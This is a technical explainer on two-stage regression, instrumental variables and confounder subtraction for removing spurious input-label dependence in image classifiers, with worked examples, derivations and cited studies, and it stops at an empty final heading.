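# Two-stage regression for removing spurious dependence between inputs and labels in learned representations

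## What does two-stage regression try to remove, and what are the two stages?

Two-stage regression tries to remove associations between input and label that hold in the training data by accident and may fail elsewhere. In the first stage, the analyst regresses the inputs on variables thought to cause them and rebuilds the inputs from that regression. In the second stage, the analyst fits a model that predicts the label from the rebuilt inputs. Economists have used a version of the method since the 1920s to work out how demand for a good responds to its price. Its use on images, and on the numerical features that neural networks compute from images, is far more recent, and current versions make different assumptions about what causes what.

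The usual example involves cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical set of labelled photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in a desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy photograph of a cow on a sandy beach.

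The network would do this because the landscape predicts the label better than the animal's shape does in the training data. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, supposes that 99% of the training photographs show the animal on its usual ground, against 80% of the test photographs. Suppose also that cows and camels are equally common, that shape alone would give the correct answer 90% of the time, and that mistakes about shape are unrelated to the landscape. In the training data, a camel appears as a cow-shaped animal on sand with probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and a cow does with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. A cow-shaped animal on sand is therefore a camel with probability 0.099/0.108, about 92%, and a network that has learned the training data perfectly answers "camel". It follows the landscape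 whenever landscape and shape disagree. This is the best rule for the training data, where it is 99% accurate, but it is only 80% accurate on the test photographs, where shape alone would have been 90% accurate. If new photographs paired animals and landscapes at random, the network would be right half the time.

X is the input (the pixels, or features computed from them) and Y is the label. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation between X and Y spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Such a correlation is exposed by dataset shift, a difference in the joint distribution of X and Y between the training data and the data on which the model is used.

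*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports real cases of the cow on the beach problem, using a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five tags included "water" and "beach" but never "cow". These few photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper's main experiment used images from wildlife cameras fixed in one place. A classifier made errors on 19.06% of images from locations it had trained on and 41.04% from new locations in the same region, with a similar mix of species. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56% but did not close the gap, so the scenery around the animal cannot fully explain it.

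Arjovsky and colleagues built a cleaner test from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave low digits one label and high digits the other, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and then coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training produced 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given the same digits in grey scored about 73% on both.

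It is harder to say how much of this holds for larger models. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that more accurate image classifiers tend to depend less on backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, by placing objects from 33 categories in front of 20 kinds of generated background. Accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, though it barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. On ordinary photographs, however, they traced only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background. The two results are reasonably consistent, because a background that usually agrees with the label does little harm until someone changes it.

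Ordinary test questions can hide the problem. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced everyday pictures with noise, and the eight models they tested still answered a common-sense question about the missing picture correctly more than 95% of the time on average. On pictures that defy expectation, such as a black banana, people scored 96%, while GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models, scored 60%, compared with 86% on everyday pictures. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its score is a poor guide to current models.

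### Confounding, selection and causal graphs

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) states the rule that connects the graph to data: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not influence. For the photographs, let Y be the animal and C the landscape. Both affect the pixels, X, so the graph has the arrows Y → X and C → X. If these were the only arrows, the landscape would be only a nuisance, because its color would carry no information about the animal. The spurious dependence requires a further link between C and Y.

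One such link is confounding, in which a third variable influences both input and label. A region's climate affects what grows there, and so the colours in a photograph, and it also affects which animals people keep. Input and label then correlate along the path X ← C → Y, even if neither affects the other. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the peak season, so anyone who ignores the season may conclude that higher prices increase sales. The season is on record, but large conferences also raise both prices and sales, and no analyst has a complete list of them. C denotes a recorded confounder and U a hidden one.

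Selection bias also produces a spurious association, but without any common cause. Chaibub Neto describes a database of cows from organic farms in France and camels from deserts in the Middle East. In the graph, a variable S equals 1 when a photograph gets into the database, and it has arrows into it from both Y (the animal) and C (the landscape). Animal and landscape might be unrelated in the world at large, but the database contains only cases with S = 1, and among those a sandy background means the Middle East, which means a camel. A second database, with cows from semi-arid African grassland and camels from the Sahara, would show a weaker association because dry grass is beige too. The joint distribution of C and Y differs between the databases, but Chaibub Neto assumes that the way an animal and a landscape together produce an image stays the same.

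He calls the landscape a confounder in this case too. The usage is loose but convenient, because in both cases an association between C and Y reaches the pixels through the arrow C → X. Spurious dependence is the part of the association between input and label that comes from a confounder or from the selection of the data, and two-stage regression tries to remove it.

### Does the image cause the label?

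In the graph above, the animal causes the pixels, so classification means inferring a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction. In their handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement, which produces an image. In causal prediction, the input causes the label, as when a biologist uses a stretch of genome to predict how the cell will splice it.

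The causal direction affects which quantities we can expect to stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. If X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), which is what a classifier estimates, and we have no reason to expect it to change when the mix of inputs does. If Y causes X, the stable quantity is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) shifts whenever the label frequencies change. Schölkopf later recalled in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that he and his colleagues had noticed machine-learning classifiers solving anticausal problems more often than causal ones.

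In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2022) instead draw the arrow from image to label (X → Y). They consider datasets in which annotators look at each picture and write down what they see, so the label depends only on the picture, and they add that X and Y have no confounder. A hidden common cause, which they call the design of the image, makes the pixels correlate with one another. In their running example, grass therefore tends to appear with dogs, but only the dog's face produces the label "dog", so adding grass to a picture would not change what the annotator writes.

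Arjovsky and colleagues present the same disagreement as a conversation between two students. One argues that predicting human annotations is a causal problem, which would help explain why ordinary training works as well as it does. The other gives the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy rather than from someone reading the image. In that case, the tumour caused both the image and the biopsy result.

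The disagreement is mostly about whether Y stands for the animal in the photograph or the annotator's label. The animal causes the pixels and the pixels cause the annotation, so both arrows exist. Chaibub Neto acknowledges this in a footnote, then takes Y to be the animal. When annotators make few mistakes, the animal and the annotation match in nearly every photograph, so no number of labelled photographs will show which graph to use. The analyst has to choose, and the choice matters because the methods assume different causal directions. Instrumental-variable methods assume that X causes Y through a structural function f in Y = f(X) + U, which gives the label's response if someone set the input from outside, whereas Chaibub Neto's method assumes that Y causes X. Under Wang and Jordan's full set of assumptions, there is no hidden confounder between image and label for an instrument to correct.

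### The recipe

Let A stand for the hypothesised causal variables, that is, whatever the analyst assumes without proof to influence the inputs. The general procedure is then:

1. Choose A.
2. Regress X on A, which gives X = g(A) + e, where e is what the regression leaves unexplained.
3. Use g to rebuild X as a reconstructed input R.
4. Fit a model h that predicts Y from R.

Line 2 is the first stage and line 4 is the second. Line 3 depends on A being a cause of X, and the right sort of cause. Data can show whether A predicts X, but they cannot establish this causal assumption by themselves.

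The older way of rebuilding X keeps only the variation in X that an instrument explains. An instrument Z is a variable that shifts the input, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the label only through the input. In the airline example, Wu and colleagues use fuel cost, which moves ticket prices for reasons unrelated to conferences. The first stage regresses price on fuel cost, and R is the fitted input E[X|Z], the expected price given the fuel cost. This discards all other variation in price, including variation unrelated to the confounder. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) likewise describes the method as using only a portion of the variability in the key variables.

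The other way is to subtract what a recorded confounder explains, in this case the landscape noted for each photograph. Chaibub Neto's first stage regresses each feature on both the label and the landscape, because he assumes both cause the image, and then subtracts only the landscape's estimated contribution. The result is a counterfactual input, an estimate of the features the photograph would have had without that contribution. Applying the same subtraction to a new photograph requires a record of its landscape but not its label.

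The instrument method keeps the explained part of X and discards e, whereas subtraction discards one piece of the explained part and keeps e. An analyst who confused the two, treating the landscape as an instrument and keeping the fitted inputs, would replace every photograph on grass with the average of all photographs on grass, and likewise for sand. The second stage would then receive only the landscape, yet it would still score 99% on the training data.

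### From butter and flaxseed to neural networks

The instrument method began with a problem in interpreting pig iron prices. In 1914 the economist Henry Moore reported that the price of pig iron rose with the quantity produced, and presented this as a new kind of demand curve. Philip Wright, reviewing the book a year later, suspected that shifts in demand had traced out something closer to a supply curve. In a passage quoted in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025), Wright feared that if manufacturers doubled their output in the expectation of higher prices, Moore "would not stand high as a prophet" among them. Moore's correlation described past markets correctly, but manufacturers could not use it to decide how much to produce.

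Wright published his solution in 1928, in Appendix B of a book on tariffs. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented IV Regression?*, describe 285 pages of detail about animal and vegetable oils, followed without warning by two correct derivations of the instrumental-variable estimator. Wright called it "the method of introducing external factors" and applied it to butter and flaxseed, apparently using yield per acre as the factor that shifts supply without shifting demand. The appendix also contains one of the earliest causal graphs, a device Wright took from his son Sewall, the geneticist. Some historians credited Sewall with the whole appendix until Stock and Trebbi compared its style with that of both men's known writings and found that it matched the father's.

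Economists overlooked the appendix, and others rediscovered the method in the 1940s. Wright had several instruments for flaxseed and averaged the six estimates they gave him. In 1953 Henri Theil found a better way to combine the instruments. He regressed the price on all of them at once, then used the predicted price in a second regression. This method is called two-stage least squares (2SLS), and the two stages get their name from it.

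Machine learning researchers began applying these ideas to learned representations around 2020 because they were concerned about dataset shift. Chaibub Neto's 2020 paper applied subtraction to the features in a neural network's last hidden layer. In 2022, Wu and colleagues listed computer vision and domain adaptation (transferring a model from one kind of data to another) among the uses of instrumental-variable regression.

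## Why does predicting from fitted inputs remove a hidden confounder?

In the airline example, fuel cost is the instrument and the unrecorded conferences are the hidden confounder. Suppose a $10 rise in fuel cost raises fares by $5 and reduces sales by 20 tickets. Each extra dollar on the fare then reduces sales by four tickets, and the analyst can calculate this without knowing anything about the conferences.

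The reasoning depends on Z meeting all three parts of the definition of an instrument. *Dual Instrumental Variable Regression* (Muandet, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists them as separate assumptions: relevance (Z shifts X), exclusion (Z affects Y only through X) and independence (Z is unrelated to the hidden confounder and to anything else that affects Y apart from X).

Fuel cost would violate exclusion if expensive petrol made people fly instead of driving. It would violate independence if an economic boom raised both oil prices and demand for travel. Wu and colleagues describe exclusion as untestable, and the algebra below shows why.

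### The derivation

Suppose that the structural function is a straight line, so that Y = βX + ε. Here β is the effect of the input on the label, and ε contains everything else that affects the label, including the hidden confounder U. All variables have mean zero. Ordinary least squares, the usual regression of Y on X, converges to the slope

Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = β + Cov(X, ε)/Var(X).

The last term is the bias. It is nonzero because U affects both X and ε, and more data does not shrink it. For any structural function f, Muandet and colleagues write this as E[Y|X = x] = f(x) + E[ε|X = x]. A model trained to predict Y from X learns the whole right-hand side, which is the effect of the input plus the part of the confounder's effect that can be predicted from the input.

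In 2SLS, the first stage gives X = πZ + v, where v is the part of X that Z does not explain, so the fitted input is X̂ = πZ. The slope in the second stage converges to

Cov(X̂, Y)/Var(X̂) = β Cov(X̂, X)/Var(X̂) + Cov(X̂, ε)/Var(X̂) = β.

The first fraction on the right equals 1 because v is uncorrelated with Z, so the covariance of X̂ and X equals the variance of X̂. The second fraction is zero because X̂ is a multiple of Z, and Z is unrelated to ε. Without relevance, π would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) writes out both estimators in matrix form and also shows that the term containing U persists in least squares but converges to zero with an instrument.

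If Z had a direct effect c on the label, the 2SLS slope would be β + c/π. The data determine only that sum, so a true slope of 1 with no direct effect fits the data exactly as well as a smaller slope with a direct effect that makes up the difference. With one instrument for one input, we therefore cannot test from the data whether Z has a direct effect.

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Let Z, U and e be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

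X = Z + U and Y = X + 2U + e.

The true slope is 1, but least squares estimates it as 1 + 2/2 = 2 because X has variance 2 and its covariance with 2U + e is also 2. Half of the variation in X comes from U, so when X is 1, U is about ½ on average, which adds 1 to the label.

The first stage gives π = 1, so the fitted input is Z. Substituting for X gives Y = Z + 3U + e. Since 3U + e is unrelated to Z, regressing Y on Z gives the true slope of 1. U still affects the label through the error term, where its coefficient is now 3 instead of 2 because the first stage also removed U's contribution to the input. The fitted inputs therefore give the right slope but rather poor predictions.

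### What it costs in accuracy

The table compares four predictors by their average squared error in the example. The first column of numbers is for the training distribution. In the next column, U still affects the input but no longer affects the label, so Y = X + e. In the last, someone sets X independently of Z and U, keeping its variance at 2, and U still affects the label.

| Predictor | Training distribution | U stops affecting Y | X set independently |
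|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 2X | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Structural slope on the raw input, X | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Structural slope on the fitted input, Z | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Always guessing the mean, 0 | 11 | 3 | 7 |

Each entry comes from subtracting the prediction from Y and adding the variances of the remaining terms. For least squares on the training distribution, Y − 2X = −Z + U + e, which has variance 3. For the structural slope, Y − X = 2U + e, which has variance 4 + 1 = 5. For the fitted input, Y − Z = 3U + e, which has variance 9 + 1 = 10.

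Least squares has the lowest squared error on the training distribution of any linear predictor of Y from X, because it is chosen to minimise that error. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) state this as an inequality in *Anchor regression* and warn that the difference can be large. The confounder helps predict Y as long as it behaves as it did in training, so a predictor that does not use it is less accurate under those conditions.

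When U stops affecting the label, the order reverses. The least-squares error stays at 3, but the label's variance falls from 11 to 3, so least squares now does no better than guessing the mean.

The structural slope can predict better even if the confounder still affects the new labels. If U affects them with coefficient c instead of 2, the squared error is 2 + (c − 1)² for least squares and 1 + c² for the structural slope. The two errors are equal at c = 1, so the structural slope has the lower error once the confounder has lost more than half its strength. If the confounder instead doubles in strength, least squares has the lower error, 11 compared with 17. If it reverses sign, as colour did in the test digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, the structural slope has the lower error, 5 compared with 11. An analyst who expects the confounder to persist, or to grow stronger in the same direction,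 has no reason to remove it to improve prediction.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, give a more general account of when the structural function is the safe choice. They split the squared error of any predictor g into three terms:

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ε²] + 2E[ε(f(X) − g(X))].

For least squares in the example, f(X) − g(X) = −X, so the error is 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. The −4 is the reduction in error from exploiting the confounder. If someone sets X independently of U, that term disappears and the error rises to 7, whereas the error of the structural slope stays at 5. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if at least one of the possible changes makes X independent of the hidden variables in this way, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than f.

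Their result covers changes to the input or the instrument, but not to the equation for the label. It therefore does not cover the middle column of the table, although the structural slope still does better there. They also show that another predictor may beat f when the expected changes are milder, but may do worse than f if the analyst has misjudged which changes will occur. Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a compromise between least squares and 2SLS for changes of limited size.

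Experiments with other methods show a similar tradeoff. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports an example in which a non-causal model had lower error than a causally constrained one on data like the training data, but higher error when the correlations among the inputs changed. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) tested text classifiers after replacing with noise the words that people had not marked as reasons for the label. In one comparison, accuracy fell by about 10% on text from the same source and rose by only 1.5% on text from elsewhere. In another, it fell by 6.2% on text from the same source and by 2.3% to 5.5% on text from elsewhere. Neither paper used an instrument, so these results do not measure how much accuracy is lost with 2SLS, but they suggest that the gain under shift can be much smaller than the loss without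 it, or may not appear at all.

### Raw or fitted inputs at test time

The second stage estimates its slope from fitted inputs, but users normally apply that slope to raw ones. In *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the second stage is fitted on only the expected features given the instrument, but the function it returns takes the raw input x.

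One reason to apply the estimated slope to raw inputs is that a new photograph often comes with no record of the instrument, so its fitted input can't be computed. The same slope also has half the error on raw inputs as on fitted ones in the table (5 against 10 in training, and 1 against 2 once U stops affecting the label), because the part of X that came from U still affects the label through X. The first stage discards that part to keep U from distorting the slope estimate, and there is no reason to discard it once the slope is known. When someone sets X independently, the instrument no longer helps predict X, and the fitted input gives an error of 8, against 7 for guessing the mean.

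One exception is when the confounder's effect on the label reverses sign. The fitted input then has an error of 2, and the raw input has an error of 5. The discarded part of X would have raised the label by U, while the confounder lowers it by 2U, so leaving both out happens to cancel some of the error, which would be hard to plan for.

An analyst who has the instrument at test time could also use the control-function method. Wu and colleagues describe this method, which keeps the raw input in the second stage and adds the first-stage residual X − X̂ as another predictor. In the example, that residual is exactly U. The second stage then finds coefficients of 1 on X and 2 on the residual, and the training error falls to 1, well below that of least squares. But this predictor relies on the confounder, so its error rises to 5 when U stops affecting the label. Dropping the residual term from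 the fitted predictor leaves only the structural slope on X.

Using an f learned from fitted inputs to predict from raw ones also depends on the shape of f. Fitted inputs vary less than raw ones (their variance is 1 against 2 here), and an instrument with only two values produces only two distinct fitted inputs. Two points are enough to determine a straight line but not a curve, so this step relies heavily on the assumption that f is linear. If f is curved, the average of f(X) also generally differs from f applied to the average X, so the second stage needs a different design. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if new inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs and f may take a sufficiently flexible form, nothing can be guaranteed without an assumption about how f continues there.

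### More inputs than instruments

Images have many inputs, and one instrument cannot separate their effects. Suppose that

X₁ = Z + U₁, X₂ = 2Z + U₂ and Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + ε,

where U₁ and U₂ are hidden and correlated with ε. The fitted inputs are Z and 2Z, so one is always exactly twice the other. The second stage can learn that the label rises by 5 for each unit of Z, but every pair of slopes with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fits that fact equally well. The true pair (3, 1) does, and so do (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−5, 5). Even the sign of the first effect is undetermined, and a larger sample would not help.

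In general, the instruments determine the effects of d inputs if and only if the matrix of covariances between instruments and inputs has rank d, which is called the rank condition (Schur, Pfister and colleagues, 2026, *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*). This requires at least d instruments, and they must move the inputs in d linearly independent directions. In the example, a second instrument that also moved X₂ twice as much as X₁ would not help, because the rank would still be 1.

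An instrument can be categorical. Schur and colleagues consider data from several experimental conditions and use the condition itself as the instrument. 2SLS then amounts to averaging X and Y within each condition and regressing the averages of Y on the averages of X. To satisfy the rank condition, the analyst needs averages from at least two experimental conditions to fit a line with one input, and at least three to fit a plane with two inputs. A network layer with 512 features would need at least 513 experimental conditions, all of them valid instruments.

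*Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation* (Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus, 2023) covers the case of fewer instruments than inputs, such as experiments that use a few antibiotics to study the effects of thousands of species of gut bacteria. The usual 2SLS formula fails here because it requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse. The paper replaces the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which picks the slopes with the smallest norm among those that fit, and proves that the result converges to the projection of the true effect onto the directions in which the instruments move the inputs.

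In the example, the instrument moves the inputs along (1, 2), and projecting the true slopes (3, 1) onto that direction gives (1, 2). These projected slopes correctly predict that the label rises by 5 when X₁ rises by 1 and X₂ by 2. But they also predict that raising X₁ alone by 1 adds 1 to the label, when it adds 3. For a change of (2, −1), which is at right angles to the instrument's direction, they predict no effect, but the true effect is 5. New photographs differ in every direction, so a classifier built this way would depend heavily on slopes that the data never determined.

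Ailer and colleagues get around the shortage of instruments by combining estimates from experiments with different instruments, which recovers what one experiment with all of them would have shown. Schur and colleagues show that fewer instruments can suffice if only a few inputs affect the label, but even this requires enough instruments. In the two-input example, an analyst who knew that only one input mattered still couldn't tell whether the slopes were (5, 0) or (0, 2.5). *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) points out that the compromise between least squares and 2SLS has a unique solution even with too few instruments. Its purpose, however, is robust prediction, not recovering the causal slopes.

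### Weak instruments

The derivation treated π as known, but in practice the first stage has to estimate it, and the estimate fits some of the noise in X. Part of that noise is U, so the fitted inputs still contain a little of the confounder, and they contain more of it as the number of instruments grows. With as many independent instruments as training examples, the first stage would reproduce X exactly, and 2SLS would be identical to least squares.

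The usual measure of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F statistic, which compares the variation in X that the instruments explain with the amount they would explain by chance. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) gives the statistic for p instruments as F = π̂ᵀZᵀZπ̂/(pσ̂²), where π̂ holds the estimated first-stage coefficients and σ̂² is the residual variance. If the instruments are unrelated to X, F is about 1. By a common rule of thumb, instruments are weak if F is below 10.

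Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995) explain in *Problems With Instrumental Variables Estimation* that 2SLS keeps roughly 1/F of the least-squares bias. With 100 instruments, they calculate that it keeps 50% when the expected F is about 2, 20% when F is about 5, and 9% when F is about 11. Suppose we weaken the instruments in the first example until X is almost entirely U. Least squares then gives a slope of about 3 instead of the true 1, a bias of 2. With 100 such instruments, 2SLS would average about 2 if the expected F were 2, and about 1.2 if it were 11.

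Bound and colleagues found a case of this in a 1991 study by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger, which used American men's quarter of birth as an instrument for their years of schooling. Boys born early in the year started school older, so they had completed less schooling when they reached the legal leaving age. In data on 329,509 men, least squares associated each extra year of schooling with a rise of 0.063 in the logarithm of weekly earnings, or about 6.5%. With 178 instruments, made by combining quarter of birth with year and state of birth, 2SLS gave 0.081, with a standard error of only 0.011 and an F statistic of 1.9.

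They then replaced the men's real quarters of birth with random ones and repeated the analysis 500 times. Random instruments contain no information about schooling, yet the estimates averaged 0.060, close to the least-squares figure, with an average standard error of 0.015. To someone reading only the second-stage results, these precise estimates would have seemed to confirm least squares. Only the F statistic, which was always near 1, showed that the instruments were weak. *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments* reanalyses the original study and estimates the return to schooling at between 8% and 10% when it uses fewer instruments or a more reliable estimator.

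Weak instruments also magnify small violations of exclusion. If Z has a direct effect of 0.1 on the label in the first example, the 2SLS slope rises only from 1 to 1.1 when π = 1. When π = 0.05, it rises to 1 + 0.1/0.05 = 3, the same slope that least squares would give, and more data does not correct the error. Bound and colleagues suspected a similar violation in the schooling study. Men born in the first quarter earned 1.1% less than others, and differences in family income by season of birth could account for a gap of about 0.95% even if school-leaving laws had no effect.

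Economists disagree about how strong an instrument has to be. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* argues that studies of schooling and earnings need an F of at least 50. It also warns that 2SLS standard errors tend to be too small in the samples where the estimate is most contaminated, and recommends the Anderson-Rubin test instead, even when instruments are strong. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, are less concerned about weak instruments when there is one instrument and one input. In that case the standard error usually grows as the instrument weakens, so it reflects how uncertain the estimate is. They calculate that if the correlation between the first-stage error and ε is below about 0.76, a nominal 95% confidence interval loses at most five percentage points of coverage, however weak the instrument. They estimate that this correlation was at most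 0.47 in three studies, of schooling, family size and class size. They also find that discarding results with a low F makes the bias worse.

In the example with Z, U and e, that correlation is 2/√5, or about 0.89, so the reassurance would not apply. It may not apply to image features either, because it rests on economic studies with a single input, whereas a model with hundreds of features needs hundreds of instruments. The schooling study with 178 instruments seems the closer comparison.

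One remedy is to keep an example's own noise out of its fitted input. *Jackknife Instrumental Variables Estimation* (1995) does this by computing each fitted input from a first stage that leaves that example out. Another remedy is to use separate samples for the two stages, so that the noise fitted in the first stage is unrelated to the confounder in the second sample. *Two-Sample IV* (2026) shows that weak instruments then bias the slope towards zero instead of towards least squares. With the 100 weak instruments above and an expected F of 2, the slope would be about 0.5 instead of 2. This is probably the safer error for prediction, because the model underuses the input but does not absorb the confounder. Schur and colleagues show that the bias persists as the number of experimental conditions grows if each has only a few observations, and they propose an estimator that removes it by splitting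 the sample again.

### If the label causes the input

So far we have assumed that X causes Y. Yuan and colleagues assume this for photographs of animals, arguing that people can always identify the animal however the image changes. Being able to identify the animal shows only that the image contains enough information to infer it, just as the X-ray contained enough information to infer the tumour that caused it.

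Suppose instead that X = Y + Z + V, where Y is the animal (treated as a number for simplicity), Z is something about the camera, V is noise, and all three are independent with variance 1. This example has no confounder. The fitted input is Z, which is unrelated to Y, so 2SLS gives a slope of zero. This slope is causally correct, because editing a photograph does not change the animal that was photographed, but it is useless for classification, because 2SLS has removed the real signal. The 2SLS predictor always guesses the mean and has a squared error of 1, while least squares gives a slope of 1/3 and a squared error of 2/3.

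A variable that shifts the image by changing the animal also fails as an instrument, because it affects Y without passing through X, which violates exclusion. If Y = Z + V and X = 2Y + W, where W is more noise, 2SLS gives a slope of ½, the reciprocal of the animal's effect on the image. The image's effect on the animal is still zero. The slope might be useful for prediction, but the derivation above doesn't support that.

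Christiansen and colleagues consider a mixed case in which one input causes the label and the label causes a second input. They show that the second input behaves exactly like a confounded input with no effect of its own, so the structural function does not use it. Leaving it out is the cautious choice if it could shift arbitrarily in new data. But in a photograph where the animal affects every pixel, this leaves nothing to predict from. Their guarantee also excludes direct changes to the label, so it would not cover a new collection of photographs with a different mix of cows and camels.

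## What if the confounder has been recorded?

When the animal causes the pixels, using an instrument for the pixels removes the animal's effect on them as well as the landscape's. If the landscape has been recorded, the analyst can instead estimate how much it contributes to each feature and subtract only that. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, calls this causality-aware adjustment and gives a medical example in which Y is the severity of a disease, X is a symptom and C is the patient's age. The aim is to predict severity from the symptom without exploiting the association between age and severity, which may differ at another clinic.

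The procedure has four steps:

1. In the training data, regress each feature on the label and the confounder together. This gives X = m + bY + aC + W, where W is the residual.
2. Subtract the confounder's term to get the counterfactual input X* = X − aC.
3. Train a linear model to predict Y from X*.
4. For a new case, compute X − aC with the value of a from the training data, and give the result to the model.

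The label has to be in the first regression because older patients in this example also tend to be sicker. A regression on age alone would attribute some of the disease's symptoms to age.

Step 4 requires the new patient's age but not their label. By the equation in step 1, X − aC equals m + bY + W, so the observed symptom already includes the label's contribution. It also includes aC, which the analyst needs the patient's age to subtract, even if the training data has been cleaned. With an instrument, the analyst could apply the structural slope directly to raw inputs, because the confounder's contribution to the input affected the label. Here that contribution has no effect on the label, so the accuracy of a prediction that includes it depends on how age and severity are associated in the new data.

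Chaibub Neto shows that the analyst does not need to know how the features affect one another or how the confounders affect one another. In a linear model, those relationships show up as correlated residuals, and the coefficients a and b include both direct effects and effects that reach a feature through other features. The analyst does need to have recorded every confounder, and the coefficient a must be the same in the new data.

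### Subtraction and residualisation compared

Residualisation is the more common method, especially in brain imaging. It regresses each feature on the confounder alone and keeps what is left over. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, compares the two methods when the label causes the input. Suppose that X, Y and C all have mean 0 and variance 1, and that r is the correlation between age and severity. His first theorem, for one confounder, gives the covariance of each version of the input with the label:

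- raw input: Cov(X, Y) = b + ar
- counterfactual input: Cov(X*, Y) = b
- residualised input: Cov(Xᵣ, Y) = b(1 − r²)

In the first line, b comes from the path Y → X and ar from the path X ← C → Y. With several confounders, r² becomes the share of the label's variance that they jointly explain. Because 1 − r² lies between 0 and 1, the counterfactual input's covariance with the label is at least as large, in absolute value, as the residualised input's, which is his second theorem.

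Suppose age (C) and severity each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If severity affects the symptom by 0.5 and age affects it by 0.4, the raw covariance between severity and the symptom is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74, of which 0.24 is spurious. Subtracting 0.4C from the symptom reduces the covariance to 0.5.

Residualisation first regresses the symptom on age alone, which gives a coefficient of 0.7. Age itself accounts for 0.4 of this. The other 0.3 arises because a patient who is one unit older is on average 0.6 units sicker, and each unit of severity adds 0.5 to the symptom. Subtracting 0.7C leaves a covariance of 0.74 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.32. This removes the spurious 0.24 and also 0.18 of the real signal.

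A larger covariance does not guarantee better predictions, since doubling an input doubles its covariance with the label and tells us nothing new. Chaibub Neto therefore compares squared errors too. He proves that with one or two features, and no dataset shift, the counterfactual input never has the higher error. The same is true for any number of features. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals W, b is now the vector of the label's effects, and q = bᵀΣ⁻¹b, the error of the best linear predictor is

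1/(1 + q) for counterfactual inputs, and 1 − (1 − r²)²q/(1 + (1 − r²)q) for residualised inputs.

The first error is never larger than the second. In the example, Σ is 0.35, so q is about 0.71 and the errors are 0.58 and 0.80. The raw input has an error of 0.45, the lowest of the three, because age helps predict severity as long as the two remain associated.

Chaibub Neto offers only a conjecture about classification accuracy, but his simulations are consistent with it. Subtraction was at least as accurate as residualisation in all 1,000 simulated datasets of each type, including those where the true relationships were not linear.

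### Marginal and conditional removal

Both methods are meant to remove the confounder, but in different senses. The residualised input is uncorrelated with age, while the counterfactual input still has a covariance with age of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, because it reflects severity and older patients are sicker.

Among equally ill patients, the reverse is true. The counterfactual input, 0.5Y + W, does not contain age, but the residualised input, 0.5Y + W − 0.3C, does. If two patients are equally ill and one is a unit older, the older one's residualised symptom score is 0.3 lower on average. Residualisation has removed the overall association with age by introducing a bias against older patients at each level of severity.

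Statisticians call the first kind of removal marginal and the second conditional. Chaibub Neto points out that the correlations of residualised inputs match a graph in which symptom and age are unrelated and each affects severity, not one in which the disease causes the symptom. Conditional removal seems better for diagnosis, since a doctor wants equally ill patients to get equal scores. If the goal were equal average scores for every age group, however ill its members, residualisation would achieve it but subtraction would not. How to check the result also depends on the kind of removal. After subtraction, predictions should be unrelated to the confounder among cases with the same label.

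Subtraction relies on the label causing the input. Suppose instead that X = C + e and Y = X + u, where C, e and u are independent with variance 1. Age (C) then affects the label only through the input, so there is no spurious dependence to remove. Regressing X on Y and C nevertheless gives a coefficient of 0.5 on each, although age's true effect on the input is 1. Subtracting 0.5C from X raises the squared error in predicting Y from 1 to 1.2. The regression still fits well, and the analyst could not tell from its output that the input causes the label.

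### When the association between confounder and label changes

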